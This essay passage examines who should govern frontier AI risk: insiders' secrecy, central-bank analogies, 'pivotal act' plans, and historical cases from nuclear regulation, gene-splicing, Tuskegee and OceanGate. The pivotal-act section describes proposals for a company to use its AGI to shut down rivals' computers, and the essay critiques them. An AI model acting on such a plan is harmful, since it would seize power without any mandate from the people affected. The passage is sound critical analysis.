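So far the insiders have at least made their case openly, though a utilitarian might not require them to. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick concluded that an act might therefore be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly, because openness would set a bad example or cause alarm. He also thought it might be right to teach some people a moral rule that it would be wrong to teach others. He added that utilitarians had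 better keep this doctrine itself fairly quiet.

Bernard Williams used the term "Government House utilitarianism" for an arrangement in which an enlightened few work out what is best while the people they govern follow simpler rules. Peter Singer explains in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* that the name refers to the residences of British colonial governors. Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, attributed the problem to the demand for complete impartiality, which separates the justification of an act from the dispositions that make up a person's moral character.

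In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick by arguing that if consequences decide what is right, secrecy must sometimes be right. According to Hooker's *Publicity in morality*, they still accept that there are strong reasons to support openness in most circumstances. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, finds most of the usual objections weak, because a utilitarian can reply that deception is generally wrong and that this case is an exception. Cholbi's own objection, which is harder to answer, is that a moral theory also has to justify who bears which burdens. Whether a burden is justified depends partly on what the people who carry it could accept from their own point of view, and nobody can settle that without their knowledge.

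For AI, this suggests treating dangerous facts differently from the rules for handling them. A company has excellent reasons to hide the details of how a model helped a tester design a toxin. Those reasons hardly apply to its rule on how much help is too much, because a broad statement of the rule would teach a poisoner very little. If the company hides the rule because the public might reject it, it is relying on Sidgwick's argument, and the people at risk cannot accept or dispute a rule they have never seen.

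### How democracies hand decisions to experts

Democracies keep some decisions out of politicians' day-to-day control. Central banks set interest rates partly because a government facing an election is tempted to cut them and deal with the inflation later. Supporters of insider control argue that politicians neglect distant catastrophes for similar reasons, so central banks look like a helpful precedent.

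Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when such independence is legitimate. The table compares four of his conditions with what central banks and AI companies typically do.

| Condition | Central bank | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate set by law | The legislature defines its job and powers | Founders and directors choose its purpose |
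| Clear aims | Often a published inflation target | Safety, revenue and a mission, in proportions the company chooses |
| Published reasons | Regular reports, minutes and testimony | Test results and safety policies, largely on the company's own terms |
| Removal by known procedures | The law says who can dismiss its governors and why | Directors or shareholders can dismiss executives, but the public cannot |

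The companies come closest to meeting the standard for published reasons and fall furthest short on the legal mandate. Some are public benefit corporations, whose charters name a public purpose and let directors give up profit for it. That is better than nothing, but the companies choose the purpose themselves, like a central bank that sets its own inflation target. Tucker would also leave major choices about values, or about which citizens gain and lose, to elected politicians. Many of the hardest decisions about AI are of that kind, for the reasons Dahl gave.

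These conditions become relevant when a company says it should keep a decision because it will serve the public better than the public's representatives would. An ordinary business, such as a bakery, does not need to meet them. A legislature could in principle grant companies such a role by passing a law that gave them a defined safety task, required them to publish their reasons and let somebody take the task away. Insiders who wanted authority on those terms could ask for it. Until they receive it, they lack the mandate a central banker has, even if their judgement is just as good.

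### Acting alone to prevent catastrophe

Some people who fear AI think the first company to build a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) should use it to shut down the other companies trying to build one. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. They believe an unsafe AGI could kill everyone, and that if the other companies carry on, one of them will eventually build one. They call such a shutdown a *pivotal act*, a single action large enough to move humanity off a dangerous path. The usual example, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. He thinks anything gentler would fail to stop the next developer.

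The researcher Andrew Critch, who had heard the argument from dozens of people, largely accepts its premises in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He rejects its conclusion because it assumes that the company must do everything itself. He argues that well before a company reached AGI, it would probably have startling abilities that it could show to influential, neutral outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

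Much of Critch's case concerns the harm the plan would do before anyone carried it out. A company preparing to sabotage its rivals has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions stop cooperating with it, and its own staff start to distrust newcomers who express doubts. As people change jobs, word of the plan gets out, and rivals who fear for their property and safety race harder. If the company gets its powerful system, it will be under pressure to use the system quickly, before anyone can prepare a defence. Critch noted with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy. He wanted humanity to develop ways of disabling dangerous hardware in an emergency, but thought AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

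One commenter answered that people who favour pivotal acts mostly do so because they expect governments and the UN to do nothing, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Critch's sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes dividing the work among many states and companies. They might, for example, build a network of devices that disable computers running rogue AI with electromagnetic pulses. Yudkowsky asked who would run this network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused.

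A committee of governments would have to answer those questions just as a company would. But when states need one another's cooperation, each can refuse it, and their courts and voters can object before the network is built. A company that strikes by surprise gives nobody the chance to refuse or object. It also risks everything on its belief that its own AGI is safe, and someone else ought to check that belief in particular.

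### Shareholders, a state project or ordinary citizens

Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who named the unilateralist's curse, proposed "open global investment" in 2025. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares worldwide, including to rival governments. The host government would set safety rules and could block dangerous products, but would promise not to seize the companies. Of the five things a company can yield, the host government would have a veto but not ownership.

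Bostrom's argument from fairness is stronger than it may sound. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so an American state project would exclude the other 95.8% even if it stayed fully democratic. He estimates a Gini coefficient of about 0.96 for stakes in such a project, against perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. But the comparison equates a citizen's vote with an investor's dividend. Shareholders have influence in proportion to their wealth, and Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little. His illustration also includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each, which could let insiders control the company even if half the world's people owned part of it.

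Nationalisation would at least give the decision to a body with a public mandate. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests ways to make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the US government should bring AGI development under its direct control. Under these proposals, Congress would give a board binding power to approve or forbid the training of new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Dissenters could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case, and the project would have to resolve their complaints. Auditors inside the project would examine how it managed risk, a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and planners would prepare for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

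The project meets Tucker's demand for a legal mandate better than any private company does. But its board would consist of technical experts, so Dahl's objection still applies. They would decide how much risk the public should bear, with no special qualification to make that decision. The project would also put the builders and their overseers under one government, the arrangement that people worried about tyranny fear most.

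In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such assemblies usually consist of ordinary people chosen by lot, who hear evidence and deliberate. Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions, but each can leave to catch a hare. Each would rather share the stag, and leaves only after losing trust that the others will stay. Likewise, AI companies and governments would keep to a slower pace if they could be sure their rivals were doing the same.

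That assurance requires verification, and every side has to trust whoever does it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which helps with verification. But Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators who are brought in by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They also report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to back an international slowdown, so plenty of insiders do not want to keep these decisions to themselves.

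An assembly would be well suited to judging the moral trade-offs that Dahl thought experts had no special gift for, and it could include people whom any national project leaves out. But it would have much less power to get its decisions adopted, because nobody would have elected its members and the US and Chinese governments could ignore them. Estlund's question about what makes someone boss also applies to the members, though less forcefully if they only report and recommend.

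### When an elected government acts illegitimately

Insiders can fairly say that all this is too generous to governments, since winning an election does not make everything a government does legitimate. Estlund accepts that the authority of unjust laws must have limits. Brennan goes further. In a later version of his principle, which Munn quotes, political decisions are presumed legitimate only when competent bodies make them competently and in good faith. An official's decision to use a safety power to punish a critic fails that test, regardless of how many votes the president won.

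The record of nuclear weapons is a serious objection to the claim that a government has the right to decide about AI merely because voters elected it. In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), Dahl himself wrote that the political processes of democracy "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy. As van Buuren points out in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, every American president since 1945 has had the sole legal authority to start a nuclear war. Secrecy has also kept the public away from the decisions. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* adds that no single state can govern such weapons democratically, because most of the people they could kill have no vote there. The same is true of any AI system that could start a pandemic.

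A company that believes the government would use a system unlawfully is justified in a good deal of resistance. It may refuse to build the system, give its reasons in public and go to court to challenge an order to build it, and its staff may resign. None of this requires the insiders to have authority over anyone else. A soldier who rightly refuses an illegal order does not take command of the regiment. When one department abuses its power, the courts, the legislature and voters at the next election still have a better claim than the company to decide what happens instead.

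The reply is much stronger where those bodies have stopped working. If a ruler has captured the courts and cancelled elections, insiders may have nobody legitimate to turn to, and keeping a dangerous system out of the ruler's hands could well be right. Even then, the argument supports only withholding or disabling the system, because the ruler's lack of authority doesn't give insiders the authority to use it on everyone else. Insiders who decide alone that things have gone that far also have a conflict of interest, since they stand to keep the technology and the revenue. While any independent court still sits, they should take the case there first.

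## Scientists who governed their own dangerous research

Insiders have kept control of dangerous work before, and open archives now document much of what they did. Case histories can show how something happens, such as how a conscientious official comes to sign a misleading letter, but finding out how often it happens requires statistical studies of many organisations. Historians also prefer scandals and rarely write about laboratories where a colleague quietly talked somebody out of a bad idea, so famous disasters are over-represented in the record and in the four cases here. In two of these cases the insiders worked for the US government, so their failures count against governments as well as insiders.

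### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, chiefly to run a state monopoly on nuclear weapons and materials. A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, let private companies build reactors and required the AEC both to encourage this new industry and to protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that one agency could not do both jobs. They wrote as staff historians of the AEC's successor, so their conclusion calls for some caution, though they also credit the AEC with much conscientious work.

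The commissioners knew that one bad accident could finish the industry, and they did not think they were trading safety for growth. But they also thought nuclear power would do enormous good, and in 1955 one of them, Willard Libby, warned that it might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The following year a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside reactor experts advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it could run there safely. Commissioner Thomas Murray told Congress about the advice. The AEC then offered its congressional overseers a copy only if they kept it confidential, and refused to give one to the governor of Michigan. It approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company resolve the doubts before loading fuel. Congress responded in 1957 by writing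 the panel into law and requiring it to publish its advice. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, without a significant release of radiation.

Congressional staff had also considered giving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it, mainly because they thought qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. Their reasoning is a version of the insider argument's second premise, that only the builders know enough.

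#### The accident study that the AEC did not publish

In 1957, while Congress was debating insurance for reactor owners, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the damage from the worst accident they thought possible. Their report, WASH-740, put it at up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. They thought such an accident extremely unlikely but had too little experience of reactors to say how unlikely. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which provided up to $560 million of private and government coverage for each accident.

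The Act was due to expire in 1967. At a 1964 hearing, Representative Chet Holifield, a leading member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, asked the AEC almost in passing to update the study. *Dilemma over Disasters*, a chapter of J. Samuel Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), uses the agency's internal papers to reconstruct what followed.

Reactors had grown, so each one held more radioactive material. The Brookhaven scientists found that if every safety system failed, an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths, and a later draft estimated $17 billion in damage. These numbers were a problem for the AEC because they would help opponents of nuclear power, especially the coal lobby. But if Brookhaven assumed that the safety systems worked, the damage would look so small that Congress might see no need for the insurance.

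Clifford Beck, the physicist who led the update for the AEC, first suggested a short summary without figures, with the technical detail to follow months later. He then took the drafts to a committee of the industry's trade association, whose members wanted only a few bland phrases. One commissioner, John Palfrey, objected that the AEC was considering reactors close to cities while arguing that their owners still needed government insurance. In effect, it was treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too big for the companies to bear, and hiding the study would look even worse.

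In June 1965 the commissioners sent Congress a two-page letter that mentioned the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study but gave no figures. Another commissioner, James Ramey, persuaded a trade journal not to report that the study existed. Beck and Palfrey went along. In August, when an anti-nuclear campaigner asked for the new report, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

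Walker calls the decision understandable, ill-advised and inept. In the AEC's defence, he says the study contained no vital new knowledge about reactor safety, because any engineer could have guessed that a bigger reactor would do more damage. He is right about engineers, but legislators needed the $17 billion figure because they were deciding how to insure the public, and it was about 30 times the $560 million available.

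The Joint Committee was supposed to act as a check on the AEC, but it was at least as eager for nuclear power to grow. Holifield read the letter in draft and approved it. An outside institution that shares the insiders' aims so completely adds little protection because it is likely to make the same mistakes.

#### One in a million

The AEC was reticent because it believed a catastrophe was almost impossible, but it had little evidence for this. A contractor that studied the operating record in 1965 could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no worse than one in 500 per reactor per year. The true figure was probably much lower, as the contractor believed, but nobody could demonstrate it. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that experts nonetheless settled on about one in a million.

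Outsiders kept asking for the unpublished study. The AEC refused Senator Mike Gravel's request, then released the study in 1973 after a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue. By then it had hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the odds of an accident properly. Senior officials hoped his report would overshadow the old one. Ramey feared what it might contain and resisted it until Rasmussen produced a reassuring preliminary figure.

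Rasmussen's team traced thousands of ways in which valves, pumps, power supplies and people could fail, and combined their probabilities. Their draft of August 1974 put the chance of a serious accident at one in 17,000, nearly 60 times the figure the experts had assumed. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several systems at once, whereas the regulators had concentrated on a large pipe breaking.

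The study had serious flaws of its own, and in January 1979 the government withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the signs and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. The insiders had been wrong about a technical question central to their expertise. They found out partly because senators, rival agencies and litigants, most of whom knew far less about reactors, would not accept their assurances.

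#### The cooling hearings

Something similar happened with emergency cooling systems, which are meant to flood a reactor that has lost its normal coolant. In late 1970 and early 1971, government engineers tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The AEC kept the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee while it rushed to issue interim rules. At the time, the AEC was under pressure to license plants faster, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support a new type of reactor.

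The engineers had good reason to doubt that the test meant much, because the model core was 9 inches long and a real one was 144. But the AEC had also diverted money from the larger experiments that could have settled the question. Safety committee minutes from about 1970, now in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files, show that a Dr Rosen already believed computer models could not predict what would happen if a large cooling pipe broke.

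These doubts came out in public hearings that began in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974), who took part on the critics' side, list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The members of the hearing board were also AEC employees. Even so, 135 days of testimony showed that the agency's own experts disagreed about the interim rules, and the final rules included what Walker and Wellock call small but important changes.

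The critics were not necessarily right about everything. The Federation of American Scientists (1975) quoted a review in which physicists found that no existing computer code could adequately describe the flow in a damaged reactor. The physicists also noted that many, perhaps most, of the engineers who designed reactors thought the new rules excessively cautious. The hearings forced the AEC to defend its confidence before people who wanted to prove it wrong. Those opponents had to know the subject, which is why campaigners against individual plants became technically proficient, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*.

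Doubts that stayed inside the agency had less effect. In *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, written in September 1972, Stephen Hanauer (1972), a senior safety adviser, recommended that the AEC stop accepting containments that rely on water or ice to condense escaping steam. He granted that the design had some safety advantages but thought the disadvantages greater. A colleague, Joseph Hendrie, replied within days that banning it was an attractive idea, but that reversing the policy then "could well be the end of nuclear power". Hendrie, an able engineer who was the country's chief nuclear regulator by the time of Three Mile Island, did not argue that Hanauer was wrong about the engineering.

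#### After the break-up

For years the AEC, the Joint Committee and the industry had agreed that an independent regulator would be premature. According to Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004), they feared it would be too strict. By 1973 most of them had changed their minds, partly because public distrust had become a commercial problem and partly because they hoped a new agency would issue licences faster. Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974 and gave its safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

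The new NRC opened with a staff of about 2,000, nearly all from the AEC's regulatory side, so the expertise that insiders had treated as a reason to keep control moved to another employer. But the staff could also bring their old habits with them. Within a year critics were calling the NRC the AEC under another name. In January 1976 an engineer, Robert Pollard, resigned and then complained in a national television interview that his superiors kept telling him not to raise safety concerns. An internal investigation found that his superiors had considered the concerns and disagreed with him.

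The Three Mile Island accident happened under the new regulator, the NRC, so independence was not enough to prevent accidents. It did mean that officials whose job was to promote reactors could no longer overrule those whose job was to judge them. The accident led the NRC to impose many new requirements, but Nichols and Wildavsky argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each added safety device interacts with the rest of a plant, sometimes creating new hazards. A regulator may therefore need engineers who can tell it when adding more equipment would make a plant less safe.

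### Plant managers who inspected one another

In 1979, soon after the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities that owned American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. It is probably the best example anywhere of successful *self-regulation*, in which a company, profession or industry sets and enforces its own rules. The standard account, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on well over a hundred interviews. Rees describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force in changing them.

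The title comes from the utilities' realisation that they would all suffer for one another's mistakes. Another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country, including the well-run ones, so each utility had a selfish reason to care how safely the others ran their plants.

INPO sent teams of engineers and operators, some on loan from other utilities, to spend a week or two at each plant. They watched people work, compared what they saw with best practice elsewhere, and reported privately to the utility's chief executive. Staff could be frank with them because the report would not be published. Inspectors who had run reactors were also hard to fool. Devanney, a blogger with a low opinion of the NRC, thinks they were much better than the government's inspectors, whom he considers paper-pushers.

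Every year INPO gathered the chief executives in a closed session and showed them a ranking of their plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Executives found a low ranking in front of their peers harder to ignore than a technical memo. They also had a financial reason to stay in INPO, since Devanney notes that a plant outside it would have had great difficulty getting insurance. Performance improved, and emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s.

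INPO cannot take all the credit, because over the same years the NRC tightened its rules on operator training and licensing, paid more attention to small faults and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. The shutdown figures don't show how much each organization contributed.

The case of a utility that ignored INPO is a better test. Rees describes Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose managers received critical INPO reports for years, promised to improve and did little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then told the owner's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked only after a public regulator had closed the plant. Rees calls the NRC the gorilla in the closet. Utilities listened to INPO partly because they knew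 the NRC would step in if they didn't.

INPO could embarrass executives in front of their rivals, but the privacy that made it effective also limited its accountability. The NRC could read its reports, but the public, including people living near reactors, could not, and so had no way to judge whether INPO was doing its job. When a campaign group sued for copies, a federal appeals court held in 1992 that the NRC could keep reports confidential if the industry had supplied them voluntarily.

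In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant for years and had missed the damage. The NRC had let the plant run past a deadline for checking for such leaks, and its inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had strongly influenced that decision.

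Frontier AI companies could copy the visiting teams and the ranking fairly easily, but it would be harder to reproduce the conditions that made them work. Most American utilities in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so a company lost nothing by teaching another how to run its reactor. AI companies sell to the same customers, and a safety technique may be a trade secret. They depend on each other's safety only if a disaster at one would bring down the rest, and a company that expects to gain its rival's customers after an accident has less reason to help prevent it.

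### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

The biologists who first spliced genes paused some of their experiments before anyone came to harm. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to hold off on two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied, though no law required them to.

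In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace the moratorium. Nearly all were scientists, though the organisers had invited a few lawyers and journalists. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few would remain off limits. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda so that the meeting could concentrate on laboratory safety. This helped the participants reach agreement in four days, but it also meant that a group of specialists had decided which questions to consider.

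Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate. He complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. His objection to how it was lifted is the stronger one, because resuming the experiments puts part of the risk on laboratory cleaners and families who live nearby. Pausing them may delay a useful discovery, but it exposes nobody to a new germ.

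In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made following the Asilomar recommendations a condition of its grants. Private companies did not have to follow them.

That summer Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for moderately hazardous gene-splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had long been at odds with Harvard and talked about monsters crawling out of the sewers. The city council called for a pause, and the city manager appointed a board of residents to advise whether the work was safe. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They included a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer, a philosopher, and a former mayor who sold heating oil and chaired the meetings.

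The Cambridge board met in the evenings for about four months. It questioned biologists who thought the experiments safe and others who thought them reckless, visited laboratories, and staged a mock trial in which each side could cross-examine the other. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal rules, with some additions. Scientists who doubted that outsiders could judge their work had had good reason to expect a worse result. The additions required laboratories to check that their bacteria were the weakened strain and to test which antibiotics could kill them. A city committee would oversee the work. The rules would apply to everyone in Cambridge regardless of who funded them, including companies, which the federal conditions had not bound. The city council made the rules law the next month.

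The board also wrote that choices between the risks and benefits of dangerous research must not be settled within the "inner circles of the scientific establishment". Dahl said much the same of nuclear strategists. But the board's members, who were laypeople, had first spent months studying the technical evidence and had ended up close to the experts' position.

One board in one city is a small sample, and Cambridge was an unusually easy place for such a board to work because some of the world's best biologists were nearby. The members also depended on scientists who were willing to contradict their colleagues in public. If Harvard's biologists had all agreed, or if an employer had been able to silence the dissenters, the board would have had much less information. Its example still disproves the general claim that outsiders can't judge. These outsiders judged well when they had time, access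 and experts on both sides, though the process delayed Harvard by about seven months.

No one can show that Asilomar or the Cambridge board prevented a disaster, and perhaps there was little to prevent. Later research suggested that the hazards were smaller than almost everyone had feared, and federal officials began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s. Stopping was easier for the biologists in 1974 than it would be for AI companies now, because the biologists had no product on sale and no shareholders, and most of them relied on a few public funders.

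### Doctors who experimented on patients

In June 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard Medical School, published *Ethics and Clinical Research* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It described 22 studies in which respectable researchers had endangered patients, usually with no sign that the patients had properly agreed. Some doctors withheld penicillin from servicemen with throat infections that can damage the heart. Others injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly patients without telling them what the cells were, or deliberately gave hepatitis to children in an institution for the mentally disabled. Most of this work had already appeared in good journals, so editors and colleagues had read it and not stopped it.

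Beecher withheld the researchers' names because he wanted to reform the profession, not punish individuals. He thought doctors should carry out that reform themselves. He valued informed consent but doubted that it protected people reliably, because patients will agree to almost anything a trusted doctor suggests. He wrote that the better safeguard was an "intelligent, informed, conscientious, compassionate, responsible investigator". He already held this view five years earlier, when the US Army wanted to attach ethical conditions to its research contracts and he helped Harvard persuade it to treat them as guidelines rather than strict rules.

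Beecher was right that people sign consent forms without understanding them, and they still do. But the doctors in his 22 examples presumably believed they were responsible investigators, and the colleagues who promoted them presumably agreed. He offered no way to tell, before a patient was hurt, which investigators really were responsible. The insider argument has the same gap. Its fourth premise assumes that the people in charge care about safety and will act on that concern, but the argument offers no way to check this in advance.

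The US Public Health Service had begun that year to require a committee at the researcher's own institution to review any study on people before the agency would fund it. The agency was itself running one of the worst such studies, in which its doctors had been observing about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, since 1932. The doctors told the men they were treating them for "bad blood", but they were actually recording how the disease progressed untreated. They continued after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s.

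The study was known within medicine, since its doctors published results for decades, but hardly any readers objected. One reader, Irwin Schatz, wrote to the service in 1965 to object and received no answer. Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease cases for the service in San Francisco, began complaining to his superiors in 1966. In 1969 officials convened a panel, made up almost entirely of doctors, to consider whether to stop the study. The panel let it continue, with one member dissenting, on the grounds that treatment might harm men who had been ill for so long and that nobody could ever gather such data again.

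Buxtun finally gave his documents to a journalist, and the Associated Press ran the story in July 1972. The government ended the study within months. A panel of experts had reviewed the study and let it continue, yet newspaper readers with no medical training saw at once what was wrong with it. The central question was whether doctors may deceive poor men and leave them ill for the sake of knowledge, and medical training made the panel no better at answering it. If anything, years of treating the men as a source of data had made the answer harder to see.

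Tuskegee is also strong evidence against trusting governments. Federal officials designed the study, defended it and kept it going for 40 years. The press and then Congress stopped it, and they could act only because an insider, Peter Buxtun, had told them about it. A plan that puts AI under one powerful agency without protecting whistleblowers like Buxtun could reproduce the worst features of this case.

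Kennedy held hearings in 1973, and Congress passed the National Research Act in July 1974, three months before it abolished the AEC. Any institution that wanted Public Health Service money for research on people now had to have a review board. The Act also set up a national commission to work out ethical principles. No more than five of its eleven members could have done such research, so Congress could draw on researchers' knowledge without giving them a majority.

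Researchers kept more control within hospitals and universities. Each institution had its own board to review its research, and most board members were colleagues of the applicants. Federal rules later required at least one member with no tie to the institution and one nonscientist, but on a small board the same person could fill both roles. The Act did not cover companies that paid for their own experiments.

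## Companies and experts who resisted outside regulators

The scientists and doctors in the four research cases mostly wanted knowledge. OceanGate and Boeing had products to sell and customers waiting, which puts them closer to the position of an AI company. Managers at both companies thought outside inspectors would slow them down and not understand what they were inspecting. Senior American officials raised similar objections to a smaller agency that wanted to examine the financial derivatives market. Academic cryptographers refused to let an intelligence agency decide what they could publish, and they turned out to be largely right.

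### OceanGate's uncertified submersible

Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, took paying passengers about 3,800 metres down to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. Vessels that dive that deep normally have a spherical hull of steel or titanium. Titan had a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end, and no outside body had certified it.

The outside bodies that could have inspected OceanGate's submersible, Titan, were mostly private. Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and the American Bureau of Shipping, set technical standards for vessels and inspect them for a fee. Many countries let a submersible's owner choose whether to use one. OceanGate's *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019) explains why the company chose not to. It argued that most accidents at sea come from operators' mistakes, which a hull inspection does not cover. It also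 said that approval of a new design could take years, and that bringing outsiders "up to speed on every innovation" before real-world testing was "anathema to rapid innovation". OceanGate thought its own monitoring system was better than a certificate, because sensors detected the sound of breaking fibres and measured strain in the hull on every dive, so the crew could surface "well before situations become life-threatening".

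The point about operators is true but barely supports OceanGate's case, since a company can have both careful pilots and a certified hull. The claim about the sensors mattered most, and the company had not tested it properly. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026, the people aboard might need three and a half hours to surface and get out. OceanGate did not know whether the sensors would reliably give that much warning, and even an inspector who had never worked with carbon fibre could have asked how much warning they gave.

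In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations inspected the first Titan hull and objected to Rush's plan to test it at the Titanic's depth with people aboard. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) quotes part of the meeting that followed, after which Rush fired the director. Rush agreed that the company had hired the director for his attention to safety, but said the director's idea of the correct way to do things was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take".

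The director complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints of this kind, and OceanGate sued him for giving the agency confidential information. The OSHA investigator had a backlog and never began the investigation. He emailed the Coast Guard about the case, but the intended officer never received the message. In December the director gave up, worn down by the lawsuit. The Coast Guard later concluded that early intervention might have made OceanGate comply with the rules or abandon its Titanic trips.

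Other specialists warned Rush that year. In March a group of them drafted a letter saying that his "experimental approach" could have results "from minor to catastrophic", as Marine Technology News reported. The Coast Guard says more than 20 people signed it. The Marine Technology Society denies in its *Message from MTS Leadership* that its submarine committee signed or sent the letter, but Rush saw a draft and called the committee's chairman to complain. Rob McCallum, who runs an ocean expedition company, also urged him to get Titan certified. Rush replied that he was tired of people "who try to use a safety argument to stop innovation", according to emails in Fortune (2023).

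These critics included people with long experience of deep submersibles, so Rush could hardly call them ignorant, and he questioned their motives instead. Established firms do sometimes use safety rules to keep out newcomers, but their motives don't affect whether a carbon-fibre hull will hold.

In April 2019 Rush took three other people down to 3,760 metres. One of them, a veteran submersible pilot, heard noises like gunshots from one part of the hull and warned Rush by email that it might have a defect. OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve dives to the Titanic. The next month a pilot found a crack about four feet long. OceanGate fired the director of engineering and eventually scrapped the hull. It told customers that a problem with its support ship had caused the delay and did not mention the crack.

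Before building a second hull, OceanGate tested two models at a third of full size. They failed at pressures equivalent to 3,000 and 3,300 metres, both shallower than the Titanic wreck. The company then changed its manufacturing method and built the full-size hull without testing a new model. It tested that hull four times in a pressure chamber, but the Canadian investigators say normal practice would be hundreds of cycles, possibly thousands.

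Titan reached the sea floor near the wreck 14 times in 2021 and 2022, which must have made the critics look wrong. On July 15, 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang as it surfaced. Four days later, a strain sensor gave abnormal readings. The company did not take the hull apart to inspect it, and left Titan outdoors in Newfoundland for much of the winter. On June 18, 2023, the hull imploded at about 3,350 metres, killing Rush and the four others aboard. The Coast Guard concluded that the sensors had recorded signs of serious damage the year before. OceanGate therefore had the evidence it needed to stop the dives, but nobody outside the company had the right to see that evidence and intervene.

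Investigators found that Rush was in effect chief executive, safety officer and main pilot, and that his board mostly listened to him. They also found that he had worked hard to avoid regulation. The company called its passengers "mission specialists" because American law set strict rules for vessels carrying paying passengers. It considered registering Titan in the Bahamas, but dropped the idea after learning that the Bahamas would require classification. An employee who was also a reservist in the Coast Guard testified that Rush said he would "buy a congressman" if it ever confronted him.

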